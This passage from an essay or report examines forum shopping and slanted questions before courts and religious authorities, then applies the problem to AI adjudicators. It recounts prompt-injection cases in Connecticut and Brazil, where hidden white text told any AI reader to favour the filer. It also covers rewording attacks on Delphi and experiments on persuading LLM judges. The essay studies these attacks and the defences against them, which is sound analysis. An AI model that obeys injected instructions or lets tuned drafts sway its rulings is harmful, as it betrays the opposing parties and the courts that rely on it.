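In January 2026, Judge John Blakey threw out a case in which the plaintiff had already conceded three times, before two other judges, that it could not properly sue the same sellers together. He called the practice a willful abuse of the judicial process and barred the plaintiff from bringing the claims again, but imposed no further penalty. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for "Willfully Abusive" and "Egregious" SAD Scheme Judge-Shopping* (2026) doubts that this will deter anyone. By May, Fackrell had noticed a new routine, in which plaintiffs drop all but one seller, wait a while and then drop the last one too. She suspects they refile elsewhere, but the courts seal so many documents that she can't be sure.

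Some plaintiffs move their claims from sceptical judges to accommodating ones. They say they are only adapting to judges who disagree about how many sellers one suit may include, which may be true.

Exceptions to random assignment give litigants another chance to influence which judge hears their case. Courts often send related cases to the same judge, which saves work and keeps rulings consistent. In October 2026 the US Justice Department sued California over ballots from suspected noncitizens. According to RedState's *DOJ's CA Noncitizen Voting Case Moves From Trump-Appointed Judge to Fierce Critic* (2026), the department named one earlier case as related and California named another, each before a different judge. The court first assigned the suit to a third judge. Within a day it had moved to the judge hearing the case California named, who had ruled against the department in January.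 RedState, a conservative outlet, argues that the suit and that case have too little in common to justify the move.

Another way to discourage judge shopping is to make it less rewarding, as the Supreme Court did in 2025 when it restricted injunctions that block a policy nationwide. A year later, challengers had found other ways to block Trump's policies broadly, as CBS News' *1 year after Supreme Court limited use of nationwide injunctions* (2026) describes. An AI moral interpreter could hardly use this remedy, since its rulings are meant to apply to everyone.

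### A planned sequence in a good cause

The flood-barrier case was objectionable partly because the association hid what it was doing. Lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) also chose cases to build precedents, and few people now think this was wrong.

In 1896 the Supreme Court allowed states to segregate people by race if the separate facilities were equal. The NAACP's lawyers, led by Charles Hamilton Houston and later Thurgood Marshall, wanted to end segregated schooling. They began with law schools and other graduate programmes, because few black students applied to them and many states offered black students no such programmes. Judges also knew from experience what a law degree was worth. Starting with primary schools would have meant asking judges to overturn daily life in the South.

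| Case | What the state offered | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Murray (Maryland's highest court, 1936) | Scholarships to study law in another state | The state's own law school must admit him |
| Gaines (1938) | Tuition fees at a law school in another state | Missouri must provide legal education within its borders |
| Sweatt (1950) | A new, separate law school | The new school was not equal, partly because it lacked the old one's reputation and connections |
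| McLaurin (1950) | Admission, but with separate seating | The separation itself made it harder for him to learn |
| Brown (1954) | Separate public schools | Separate schools are inherently unequal |

The rulings built on one another. After Gaines, a state could no longer send black students to other states, so Texas created a law school for them. After Sweatt, a state had to match an old school's reputation as well as its buildings, which no new school could do. By the time of Brown, lower courts had found that some of the segregated schools were equal, or becoming equal, in buildings, curricula and teachers' pay. The Supreme Court then had to decide whether segregation was acceptable even if everything else was equal.

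In List's model, where earlier decisions constrain later ones, the NAACP was an agenda-setter that put the question most likely to meet resistance last. But the states had lawyers in every case who could present whatever the NAACP left out. The Court also learned from the early cases what students lose when a state keeps them apart, which was relevant to the later ones. By contrast, the interpreter learns nothing from the flood barrier case about people who never received a notice.

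In 1956, after *Brown*, Virginia restricted campaigns of this kind by extending its ban on soliciting legal business to organisations that hire lawyers for suits in which they are not parties and have no financial interest. The Supreme Court struck this down in *NAACP v. Button* (1963), holding that the NAACP's litigation was a form of political expression. The law would have stopped people who could sue only with an organisation's help, much like the residents who can't afford a soil survey, while doing little to restrain a company that sues in its own name.

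The NAACP's approach had drawbacks for some of the people it represented. Derrick Bell, who had worked on school cases for its legal arm, later argued that the lawyers had pursued integration even where black parents cared more about the quality of their children's schools. A group that chooses cases for their value as precedent may not choose what is best for the people in them, even if its cause is just.

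### Building a dispute and drafting the judge's question

In the European Union, lawyers have often gone further and written the question for the court. When a national judge is unsure what EU law means, she can pause the case and refer a question, in theory her own, to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg. She then applies the answer.

In *The Ghostwriters*, Pavone found that a small group of lawyers was often behind national judges' referrals to the European Court of Justice. These lawyers looked for clients willing to break national laws that conflicted with European ones, lobbied judges to refer the cases, and ghostwrote the referrals. In an interview for Review of Democracy's *Ghostwriting the European Union* (2022), Pavone recalls judges telling him that they would consider a referral only if stubborn lawyers pushed and helped them. When he read some of the first referrals from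 the 1960s and 1970s, he kept seeing the same few lawyers' names.

To do this, the lawyers needed judges who were willing to bypass their own superiors, as a reviewer for Frontiers of Socio-Legal Studies points out. The reviewer thinks the book says too little about how the two groups' interests overlapped. Some judges may have been glad to let a lawyer do the work.

One of the most important precedents in EU law came from an arranged dispute. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who opposed Italy's nationalisation of the electricity industry, refused to pay a bill of less than 2,000 lire. Hardly anyone would go to court over such a small bill for its own sake. In *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the European Court held that European law prevails over conflicting national law.

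Sixteen years later the Court refused a case because the dispute was contrived. Foglia, an Italian wine merchant, agreed to send liqueur wine to France for a customer, Novello. According to Quimbee's *Pasquale Foglia v. Mariella Novello*, their contract exempted Novello from any tax that violated European law, and Foglia's contract with the carrier, Danzas, gave Foglia the same protection. Danzas paid a French consumption tax and Foglia reimbursed Danzas, but Novello refused to reimburse Foglia. An Italian judge then asked the European Court whether the tax was lawful.

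Foglia could have relied on his own clause and refused to pay Danzas. Both he and Novello maintained that the French tax was unlawful, and France was not a party to the case. The Court refused to answer in March 1980, and refused again in December 1981 after the judge asked a second time.

Gines Martin (2021) notes that the Court first claimed control over which references it would answer in this decision, which was widely criticised at the time. To decide whether a dispute was genuine, the Court had to examine the substance of another judge's case. Disputes must still be genuine. In the training slides *References for a preliminary ruling*, Bercea (2023) tells judges that they may refer a question only if the case is pending and they need the answer to decide it, and never hypothetically.

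But the rule is easy to satisfy. In *Mangold* (2005), a German lawyer named Helm hired a 56-year-old man on a fixed-term contract, which German law allowed because of the man's age. The man sued, claiming that this law violated European rules on discrimination, as Helm himself had publicly argued. Germany suggested that the dispute was contrived, but the Court accepted it, reasoning that a dispute can be real even if the parties agree about the law. It then ruled against the German provision.

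The Court may have been right to accept the case, since Helm had really hired Mangold and other older workers had contracts of the same kind. A ban on every arranged dispute would also have stopped Costa. The more useful objection to *Foglia* is that neither party wanted to defend the French tax. The flood-barrier case had the same defect, since nobody spoke for the farmers.

### Rewriting the question

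A court can also accept a dispute but decline to answer the question as written. In *Costa*, the Italian judge had effectively asked whether a national law was valid, which the European Court had no power to decide. The Court said it could extract the questions of European law from a badly worded reference, and answered those.

According to a summary of *Celestri and Co Spa v Ministry of Finance*, a 1985 case, the Court may set a disputed measure in its legal context to give a suitable answer, but it may not assess the facts. It can therefore correct a slanted question much more easily than slanted facts. Passalacqua and Costamagna, in *The law and facts of the preliminary reference procedure*, conclude that the procedure does little to ensure that individual parties can take part effectively, which increases the risk that the Court receives partial or unbalanced information.

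The International Court of Justice, which advises United Nations bodies on legal questions, has a similar power to reframe what it is asked. After Egypt made peace with Israel, Arab states wanted the World Health Organization to move its regional office out of Alexandria. The organisation asked the Court whether a notice clause in a 1951 agreement applied to such a move. In its 1980 opinion, the Court decided that the real issue was what rules governed a move. It found that the organisation and Egypt had to consult each other in good faith and allow a reasonable period of notice, duties that a yes or no answer about the clause could have missed.

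In 2008 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, in a question drafted by Serbia, whether the declaration of independence "by the Provisional Institutions of Self-Government of Kosovo" was in accordance with international law. This wording implied that the declaration came from institutions that had only the powers a UN administration had given them, and so could hardly declare independence lawfully. The Court held in 2010 that it was free to decide who had issued the declaration. It found that the people who signed it had not been acting as those institutions, and that the declaration broke no rule of international law. The Court limited its ruling to the declaration and did not decide whether Kosovo was a state.

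Some of the Court's judges objected that the majority had changed the question to reach its answer. Letting an interpreter rewrite a question shifts influence from the person who asked it to the interpreter. This protects against litigants but not against a biased interpreter, so it helps if everyone can read both versions of the question.

### Questions to a mufti

Religious authorities are the closest human parallel to an AI moral interpreter, because they interpret a shared moral code and often have nobody to enforce their rulings. A mufti is an Islamic jurist who answers questions about religious law. His answer, a fatwa, is not binding, and traditionally he bases it on the facts the questioner supplies. He doesn't summon witnesses or hear the other side. A judge who receives the fatwa in a lawsuit has to find out whether those facts are true.

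Jurists knew that this arrangement invites slanted questions. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Syrian scholar, advised muftis to answer only what was on the paper, even if they knew the facts were different. He said a mufti who wanted to cover the real situation should add that if the facts were such and such, the answer would be different. He also told muftis to fill in any blank spaces on the sheet so that no one could add words to the question after the answer was written.

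A conditional answer limits what a slanted question can achieve. If the interpreter had ruled that silence counts as consent *if the notice reached everyone at risk*, the association would have had to show that its notice did. But the mufti has to think of the condition, so a questioner who hides a fact that nobody would suspect will still receive an unconditional answer.

In the Ottoman Empire, clerks in the chief mufti's office rewrote people's questions in a standard form, often so that he could answer with a single word. They also replaced the parties' names with stock ones such as Zeyd and Amr. This shifted control of the wording from the petitioner to a clerk whom the office trained and paid.

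None of this stops a believer from asking several muftis and following the most convenient one. Jurists call the deliberate pursuit of lenient opinions *tatabbu' al-rukhas*, and early scholars such as al-Awza'i condemned it strongly. Rabbani explains in *What Did Imam Awzaʿi Mean by Seeking Lenient Fatwas?* that these scholars were criticising people who collected the most lenient or unusual opinions of different schools solely to escape their obligations. A believer who occasionally looks for an easier ruling out of weakness makes an error of method but doesn't leave the faith.

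According to SeekersGuidance's *Is Opting for the Easiest Fatwa Among Differing Scholarly Opinions Sinful?*, someone who hears different answers from qualified scholars may sincerely choose the easiest, since Islamic law values relief from hardship, but he should still consider the scholars' evidence and qualifications. Whether his choice is acceptable depends on his motive, which no outsider can check, so the rule relies mostly on his conscience.

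Jurists had another reason to worry about mixing opinions. The Hanafi school lets an adult woman marry without a guardian. The Maliki school requires a guardian, but doesn't insist on witnesses when the couple make the contract. If a couple made the contract without a guardian or witnesses, neither school would accept the marriage, even though each allowed one of the omissions. List's panel had the same problem, since a majority accepted each premise but no majority accepted the conclusion.

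Conscience restrains people less when money is involved. Islamic banks need scholars to certify that their products comply with religious law, so they have a reason to look for agreeable ones. *The legal implications of ‘Fatwā Shopping’ in the Islamic finance industry* (2016) examines legal restrictions in countries that have centralised this supervision. In Malaysia, for example, a council at the central bank issues rulings that bind banks and courts. A bank there can't gain much by finding a more lenient scholar, but it has a stronger reason to try to influence the council.

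### Asking a second sage

Jewish law has a rule against repeated asking. Talmudology's *Avodah Zara 7a ~ Shopping for a Psak* (a psak is a ruling) quotes the Talmud's teaching that if one sage tells someone a thing is forbidden, that person may not ask another sage and have him permit it. A parallel passage bars the second sage from permitting what his colleague has forbidden.

Medieval commentators disagreed about the reason. Some thought that a reversal would insult the first sage. Rabbenu Nissim added that conflicting rulings would make it look as if there were two Torahs. The Ra'avad held that the first ruling changes the status of the thing itself, so a later permission has no effect.

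They also disagreed about whom the rule restrains. One passage in the Tosafot, a set of medieval glosses on the Talmud, says it binds only the sage. The questioner may ask as often as he likes, because this makes the scholars look more carefully and sometimes reveals that the first one was wrong. Another passage says the questioner may ask again only if he discloses the first ruling. Rabbi Moses Isserles made disclosure the normal practice among Ashkenazi Jews in the sixteenth century. He allowed the second rabbi to overturn a plain mistake, but a rabbi who merely disagreed with the first one's judgment had to persuade him to withdraw the ruling.

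An example from the Talmud shows why a complete ban would be too strict. Yalta, a learned woman, asked Rabbah bar bar Chanah about some blood, and he ruled that it made her ritually impure. She went to Rav Yitzchak, who told her to follow the first ruling. According to *Gray Matter III, Halachic Process, Appealing a Halachic Decision*, she explained that Rabbah had always permitted blood of that shade and that his eyesight seemed to have failed this time. Rav Yitzchak accepted this and ruled in her favour. She had disclosed the earlier ruling and given a specific reason to distrust it.

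Disclosure doesn't always end a dispute. In 1706 Rabbi Aaron Hart of London approved a divorce, and Mordechai Hamburger publicly objected to it. Hart convened a court that excommunicated Hamburger, who appealed to rabbis abroad. Three of them declared the ban void. Hart defended himself in a pamphlet but accepted that he was outnumbered. Hamburger opened a breakaway synagogue in his house. Another rabbi issued a new ban and claimed that six others agreed, while a relative of Hamburger's ruled in his defence.

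Calling all this shopping would be unfair, since Rabbi Hart had been judging criticism of his own decision. The historian Yosie Levine, quoted in Talmudology, sees letters to several rabbis as a shared conversation in which nobody expected the first answer to be final. Such a conversation works only when people can tolerate an unsettled question.

A formal appeal is one way to settle a disputed ruling. The rabbinical courts in what is now Israel have had a court of appeals since 1921, originally because the British authorities insisted on it. Some rabbis still reject it as an imitation of foreign law. Rabbi Ovadia Yosef, who served on it, reported that it often found errors in lower courts' rulings. He was not a neutral observer, but if a second court could identify errors, that is some evidence that a strict ban on asking again would have done harm.

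Another weakness of the second-sage rule is that it disadvantages people who ask a strict rabbi first, so anyone who knows the local rabbis' reputations will start with the most lenient. Who chooses the first judge matters more when the first ruling is harder to reverse.

### Demanding a yes or a no

Catholics can submit *dubia* ("doubts") to the pope or the relevant Vatican office. These questions seek a simple yes or no to settle disputed points of teaching (Payne, 2023, *Read Pope Francis' response to the dubia*). In 2021 the Vatican's doctrinal office answered "no" when asked whether the Church could bless same-sex unions. Pope Francis never directly answered the questions about divorced and remarried Catholics that four cardinals sent him in 2016, according to Catholic News Agency's *Cardinals send dubia to Pope Francis ahead of Synod on Synodality*.

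On 10 July 2023, five cardinals sent Francis five new dubia. He replied at length the next day, and the Vatican's doctrinal office later published his answers (Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, 2023). In the first dubium, the cardinals asked whether the Church should reinterpret divine revelation to suit changes in culture. Francis wrote that the answer "depends on the meaning you give to the word", and he accepted "reinterpret" if it meant "interpret better". On same-sex unions, he insisted that only a man and a woman can marry, but he also asked pastors to consider whether they could give some blessings without suggesting otherwise.

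In their *Notification to Christ's Faithful* (Brandmüller, Burke and colleagues, 2023), the cardinals object that Pope Francis's letter did not follow the usual practice for answering dubia. On 21 August they sent him new versions of the questions and asked for a simple yes or no.

The revised second question was whether a pastor could sometimes bless unions between homosexual people, "thus suggesting" that homosexual behaviour was not against God's law. This combined two questions. Francis had just proposed that a blessing might be possible without that suggestion, so he could not express his view with a yes or a no. Answering yes would have conceded the suggestion, while answering no would have appeared to rule out every such blessing.

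Still, the cardinals had a reasonable complaint. They thought pastors were already using vague statements to change established teaching, and a precise question can stop an interpreter from avoiding a hard issue. Some of their other revised questions were straightforward. For example, they asked whether a penitent who refuses to resolve not to repeat a sin can validly receive absolution, and a yes or no answer would have been informative.

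Francis did not reply to the revised questions. America (2023) reports that the cardinals made them public on 2 October without his July answers, and that the Vatican responded by publishing those answers. Readers could then compare the first questions, the reply and the rewritten questions. Without the full correspondence, they might have concluded that he had refused to answer.

The cardinals' attempt to get a firm no may have backfired. In December 2023 the doctrinal office issued *Fiducia Supplicans* (Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, 2023), which allowed priests to give informal blessings to same-sex couples without changing the Church's teaching on marriage. Its introduction describes the pope's reply to the cardinals as "a decisive element" in the work. The office was already studying the subject, so it might have reached the same conclusion anyway. But the dubia had prompted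 Francis to write down the distinction that the office later used.

The declaration also records that some people thought the wording and reasons of even the plain "no" of 2021 were not clear enough. A short answer is easy to quote, but people may still disagree about what it covers. A forced choice also helps whoever selects the evidence, as it helped Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor.

### When every judge is the same model

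If a society used many copies of one model, there would be no choice of judge. Texas would gain nothing by filing in Amarillo, and a believer would hear the same answer from every sage, apart from random variation. Random assignment would have no mix of strict and lenient judges to draw from.

The association could have a choice again if the copies differed, as Klem and Peters found when they reached nominally the same model by two routes. If both routes led to an official ruling, the association could choose between them as Texas chose between towns. It could also file a case just before or just after an update, depending on which version favoured it.

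The human rules fail when the search is private. Human forum shopping is slow and usually leaves traces. Judge Blakey could count the plaintiff's earlier attempts because they were on record, and the second rabbi could ask whether another had already been consulted. The number of judges in a district, or of sages in a town, also limits the number of attempts. Tests on a private copy leave no such record and have no such limit. Even a rule requiring the association to disclose its tests would depend largely on the association's honesty.

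A copy would also weaken some of the rules about disputes and questions. The European Court became suspicious of *Foglia* partly because the contracts contained matching clauses. An AI interpreter could detect such clauses, but the association could find out which details the copy flagged as suspicious and leave them out. It could also learn how the copy tended to rewrite each draft, then submit the draft whose rewritten version best suited the association. To prevent this, the interpreter would need information that didn't come from the association, such as a submission from the farmers.

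An AI interpreter would have some advantages over its human predecessors. The judges Pavone describes let lawyers draft their questions partly because they worked under tight bureaucratic constraints. An AI could easily write its own question in every case. It would also have no dignity to protect, so a second hearing would not insult it. Rabbenu Nissim's worry about two Torahs would remain, because followers would still need to know which ruling to obey.

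Cheap rehearsal of arguments on an AI interpreter might also help people with little money. The NAACP's lawyers sometimes waited years to learn how judges would respond to an argument, while residents with their own copy of the model could test one on it in an afternoon. This would narrow the gap between the residents and the association only if both had the same access to the model and the residents had someone with time to use it.

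## Attempts to influence AI adjudicators already in use

Some judges and arbitrators already use AI systems in their work, and millions of people have asked chatbots to settle arguments on social media. A few litigants have tried to influence AI systems they thought might be reading their court filings.

### Hidden text in Connecticut

In July 2026, Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, filed a motion in the Connecticut Superior Court. It contained instructions, in tiny white text on a white page, for any AI model reading the document to agree with him. This technique, called prompt injection, involves hiding instructions in material that an AI system will process, in the hope that the system will obey them as if they came from its operator.

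*Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a person at the court noticed too much white space in the filings. Judge Walter Spader ordered Elliott to explain himself, but Elliott kept hiding messages in new filings, including one on the morning of the hearing. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes Elliott's explanation that he had decided to audit the court to see whether anyone was reading his filings, because some of its orders had contained only the word "DENIED". He said the later messages were a joke, but Spader did not believe him.

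Elliott told Koebler that the audit was harmless because nobody would find the text if the court had no AI system, and if it had one, the system's response would reveal it. But Elliott asked the AI to take his side, when an audit could have used a neutral instruction, such as asking it to mention a particular colour.

Connecticut's courts don't use AI to review filings, and Spader read the motion on paper before denying it, as an article on Mondaq reports. He sanctioned Elliott anyway, because "the wrong lies in the attempt". Elliott can no longer file electronically and has to bring his filings to the court on paper.

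Spader compared the hidden text to an *ex parte* communication, in which one party contacts the judge without the other party's knowledge, so the other party can't respond. If Elliott had made the same request in visible text, his opponent could have replied.

This comparison explains what is wrong with hidden text, but it doesn't cover most of what the industrial association might do. If the association tests 300 drafts on a copy of the interpreter and files the best one, the residents can read and answer every word of that draft, though the search that produced it stays hidden from them. Connecticut's new court rule on AI, from June 2026, wouldn't help either. It requires people to verify what AI tools produce for them, and Spader pointed out that such a rule doesn't apply to someone who manipulates what goes into the tool.

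### Hidden text in Brazil

Spader found no American precedent, so he cited a Brazilian one. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, fined two lawyers who had hidden white text in a worker's claim for unpaid wages and other benefits. The text urged any AI system to respond only weakly to the claim.

This wording fits an opposing lawyer's AI better than a court's, since the defendant is the one who responds to a claim. But the defendant never responded, and the court ruled partly in the worker's favour. According to Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, the court fined the lawyers 10% of the amount in dispute, or about R$84,250 (roughly US$16,000), and reported them to the bar. The legal maximum was 20%. Like Spader, the judge held that the attempt was enough. He punished the lawyers and not their client because only a lawyer can draft such a document and the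 client had no control over its contents.

Unlike Connecticut, Brazil's labour courts use AI. Their system, Galileu, helps judges and staff draft rulings. A national resolution allows AI only a supporting role and makes the judge responsible for the result, so Galileu was not deciding the case. But a slanted draft may still bias the judge's ruling.

Accounts differ on who found the text. A Mondaq article by the law firm Jones Walker says that Galileu flagged the passage and stopped it before the model processed it. Marques, in *Prompt injection*, also credits Galileu. Sagin instead says that the judge noticed something odd about the document and changed the colour of the font. Both could be true if the judge checked a passage that the system had flagged. If Galileu caught the text, automatic screening has worked at least once in a real court. If the judge did, the court depended on an attentive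 reader, which an AI interpreter might not have. Sagin adds that, judging by public documents, Brazil's courts generally rely on human review rather than filters that clean a file before the AI reads it.

Other Brazilian courts rely on human review too. CIJMG (2026), a research centre of the Minas Gerais courts, calls hidden prompts a form of procedural fraud and says the most effective barrier against them is how the judge uses the AI. The state court of Acre adopted this guidance in July, along with a security protocol against prompt injection (Cardozo and Silva, 2026, *Nota Técnica 24/2026*). The advice is sensible for a judge with an AI assistant, but less useful to a society whose AI interpreter has the last word, since nobody would review its rulings.

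### Why the known attempts are crude

Anyone can find white text in seconds by copying a document into a plain text editor, which Sagin advises lawyers to do with every filing they receive. This test would not detect framing, such as calling the neighbours "occupants", or reveal that a submission was chosen as the best of 300 drafts.

The court cases give little idea of how often people try to influence AI systems, because they include only people who used a detectable method and were caught. A lawyer who hid text and succeeded would not be in the record, and neither would one who reworded a brief until a chatbot agreed with it. The cases also don't show whether hidden text works, because no AI acted on it in either one.

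They do show that people will try to manipulate an AI reader even when they don't know whether there is one and have little to gain. Elliott had no organisation behind him and was not trying to set a precedent. A faction would have more to gain and could take more care.

### A judge asks about landscaping

Judge Kevin Newsom of a US federal appeals court consulted chatbots openly. In a 2024 case, a man named Snell had installed a trampoline at ground level, and his insurance covered him only if this counted as "landscaping". Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful and, on a whim, had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping. ChatGPT's answer was yes, while the answer from Google's Bard was that it depended on how broadly one defined the word.

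The court ruled against Snell because he had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational equipment, so the chatbots did not decide this case either. Newsom described his experiment in a separate opinion, which *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprints with the chatbots' answers. Newsom proposed only that judges consider using such answers alongside dictionaries and other tools. He returned to the idea in a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, according to *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025).

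Newsom saw that lawyers and judges might shop around among models or manipulate their questions to get the answer they wanted. But he didn't think this was a new problem, since they can already pick a favourable dictionary. He suspected that chatbots were harder to manipulate than dictionaries, if people fully disclosed their research. He recommended trying different wordings, reporting the whole range of results, and asking several models.

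Newsom's four answers show how much freedom a party would have to pick the one that favors it. Snell's lawyer could have quoted ChatGPT's yes and left out Bard. The insurer's lawyer could have quoted the narrower of Bard's two definitions, which excluded trampolines. Each quotation would have been accurate. Newsom also came to think that he should have asked only what the word meant in general, and not whether it covered the trampoline. Rulings on a disputed code can't avoid the second kind of question, because somebody has to apply the words to the facts.

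Full disclosure works well when a judge with nothing to gain asks the questions, but a litigant could report only the queries that helped. Judges who ask the questions themselves, as Newsom did, control the wording, but they still learn the facts mostly from the parties.

He also considered whether litigants might corrupt the text that models learn from. He thought it almost inconceivable that anyone could secretly add enough to matter, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had trained on more than 400 billion words. That argument is about the ordinary meaning of a common word, and it is less reassuring for an interpreter that learns from a few thousand past rulings, where a faction that chose the cases could supply a noticeable share of them.

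### An AI that drafts arbitration awards

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which runs private hearings to settle disputes outside court, offers an "AI arbitrator" for some construction disputes. The disputes must have exactly two parties and be decided on documents alone, with no live witnesses. Both parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator, as Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* explains.

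Each party submits its claims and evidence. The AI summarises these submissions, and the parties check that it has understood them. According to AAA's *AI Arbitrator*, the AI then identifies the main issues and writes a structured account of the case, which the parties can approve or edit. A human arbitrator reads this account and the parties' comments. The law firm Dechert says the arbitrator then directs the AI to write a legal analysis and a draft award, revises the draft and issues the final version.

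The AI does not formally decide cases, and the AAA states that it never decides one alone. But it does much of what an interpreter would do, including finding the issues, applying the law and proposing an outcome. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much the human arbitrator changes. The law firm Travers Smith notes that the AAA has given no sign that it will tell parties whether the arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. If arbitrators changed only one draft in a hundred, a party that swayed the AI would nearly always sway the result.

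Letting both sides check the summary is a protection that the flood-barrier case lacked, because the opponent can object before anyone relies on it. However, a party that confirms a summary of its own submission confirms only that the AI has repeated it faithfully. An accurate summary of a slanted submission will also be slanted, and the other side has to notice the slant. People outside the dispute cannot comment, so the check would help the farmers below the barrier only if they were one of the two parties.

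A large company could also learn from the review stage how the AI responds. A builder with fifty disputes a year would see fifty summaries and analyses, while a homeowner would see one. The builder could learn which ways of presenting a delay or a defect work well. Galanter's repeat players have the same advantage in court, although the builder could learn only from real cases.

The builder could gain little by choosing cases to shape future rulings, because an award normally binds only the two parties. The system's training may be an exception. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* says that the AAA trained the system on a large body of its past construction awards. If the AAA retrains it on new awards, a company that settles its weakest cases and arbitrates its strongest ones would gradually tilt the training data in its favor. Nobody has reported this happening.

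The recitals of the EU's AI Act also state that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that AI used in arbitration should count as high-risk when the outcome has legal effects (quoted in Corbo (2026), *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*). These limits give today's systems much less authority than an AI moral interpreter would have.

### Delphi and its users

Delphi, a research model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, came closer to an interpreter in one respect, because it gave moral verdicts with no human in between. Its developers had trained it on about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Anyone could type in an action and get a verdict on whether it was acceptable, but nobody had to follow the verdict.

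Users soon found that they could change Delphi's verdict by rewording the question. Adding that an action would make everyone happy could turn disapproval into approval, even for atrocities. This addition changes more than the framing, since an action that really pleased everyone would be easier to defend. But Delphi seemed to accept the claim when a sensible judge would have doubted it.

These users were doing something like a private search, but in public and mostly for fun. They tried many wordings and shared the most absurd results, so the screenshots don't show how often rewording changed Delphi's verdict. The later experiments on Reddit quarrels are better evidence of that. Delphi is also primitive by current standards. Its history mainly shows how quickly a crowd with free access can find a system's weak points.

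### Choosing what Grok checks

On X, formerly Twitter, users can reply to a post and ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, whether the post is true. Grok answers publicly, usually within seconds. The AI gives the verdict itself, although the verdict is about facts and isn't binding. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied more than 1.5 million of these requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, made between February and September 2025. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, they found that the bots' fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do.

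People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. A user who dislikes one bot's answer therefore has some chance of getting the opposite answer from the other. The Quint describes an argument about education in India in which Grok supported a post and another user then asked Perplexity. But the party difference alone doesn't prove forum shopping, since people may just use the bot they trust.

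The evidence that partisans choose cases strategically is weaker. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that Republicans and Democrats both asked more often about posts by Republicans, so Republicans were not mainly questioning their opponents. This could be because Republicans' posts were more common, more prominent or more doubtful, and the count of requests can't separate these explanations. Both bots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often.

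*Request a Note* (2025) examines a different system on X, Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and other users can request them. It finds significant partisan differences between the posts users wanted checked and the posts that eventually received notes. It also cites earlier research in which people preferred to challenge posts from the other party.

Not everyone who tags Grok wants an answer. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, and an AI classifier judged about a quarter of them to be rhetorical or to contain no question. Some users tagged Grok to mock the person who had posted. A faction can use a request to embarrass an opponent or to get an ally's post publicly confirmed. Confirmation is quite likely, since Grok called 51.4% of the posts true among those it judged either true or false.

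Most of this activity doesn't look organised. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 76.8% of the users in its data had called on Grok only once. But the data came from a random sample of Grok's replies, so a user who asked ten times might appear only once. A coordinated group could also spread its requests over many accounts.

Community Notes also has a bias that comes from its own rules rather than from any faction. Volunteers can write a note saying that a post is *not* misleading, but X never displays such notes under posts, so every note it does display counts against the post. Wack and Warren found 2,981 "not misleading" notes on the posts that users had asked Grok about. A group that wanted to make its rivals look dishonest could report their worst posts, and the rivals couldn't get a visible note in favour of their accurate ones.

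The same thing can happen with a bot that gives both kinds of verdict. Suppose two parties each publish 1,000 posts, 200 of them false. One party's supporters send Grok 150 of the other's false posts, while the other side sends only 50. Even if Grok judges all 200 correctly, its public record will show three times as many falsehoods from one party as from the other. Checking each verdict would reveal no error, but a researcher could still detect the campaign because requests on X are public.

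## Experiments on defences for a single ruling

A better judge might be harder to sway in the cases it hears, but it can't correct a skewed choice of cases, because the skewing happens before it reads anything. Researchers have tested several ways to build such a judge.

The tests measure different things. Repeatability means giving the same answer when the same text is submitted twice. Indifference means giving the same answer when only an irrelevant feature changes, such as the order of the parties. Correctness means giving the right answer. An interpreter that approved every plant would be perfectly repeatable and indifferent, but wrong whenever a plant was too dangerous.

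Correctness is the hardest of these to test on moral questions, because there is no answer key. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that researchers therefore can't dismiss unstable moral verdicts as noise around a true answer. Many of the experiments on defences use mathematics, code or statutes because moral questions lack an answer key, so their results may not carry over to moral disputes.

### Warnings and filters

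The simplest defence is to tell the judge to ignore persuasion. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried this on the grading of mathematics in *Can You Trick the Grader?*. Fourteen language models scored flawed solutions from 0 to 5, with and without an added remark, such as a claim that an expert had approved the solution. The mathematics was the same, so the remark should not have changed the score. The remarks raised scores by up to 8%.

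They then told one of the judges, Qwen 2.5 14B, to disregard persuasion attempts. The warning reduced the influence of some kinds of remark but had little effect on others. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make the inflation worse, because the persuasive language carried over into the reasoning.

The test used only about 100 problems, and even without a warning the remarks had raised this judge's scores by at most 1.8%, or 0.06 points, so it is hard to measure how much a warning reduces the effect. The result still agrees with *Framing Matters* (2026), which concludes from earlier work that instructions, step-by-step reasoning and steering (adjusting a model's internal activity) protect against framing only partly or only in some settings.

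A warning would also be harder to word for a moral interpreter, which can't simply ignore the association's argument.

Other defences screen the submission or change how the judge processes it. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a testing framework, RobustJudge, and used it to compare eight defences on the grading of translations. No defence was best at all three of stopping manipulation, preserving honest evaluations and keeping costs low. Breaking words into unusual pieces before the judge reads them stopped the most manipulation but also disrupted honest evaluations the most. Adding extra instructions left honest evaluations nearly intact but gave almost no protection.

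The best compromise was to have a separate language model screen each submission, which took one extra model call. On average, it rejected about a third of the honest submissions, more than any court could tolerate. It would also do little to stop the association's best draft out of 300, because that draft would look like ordinary prose.

### Training a model to argue well

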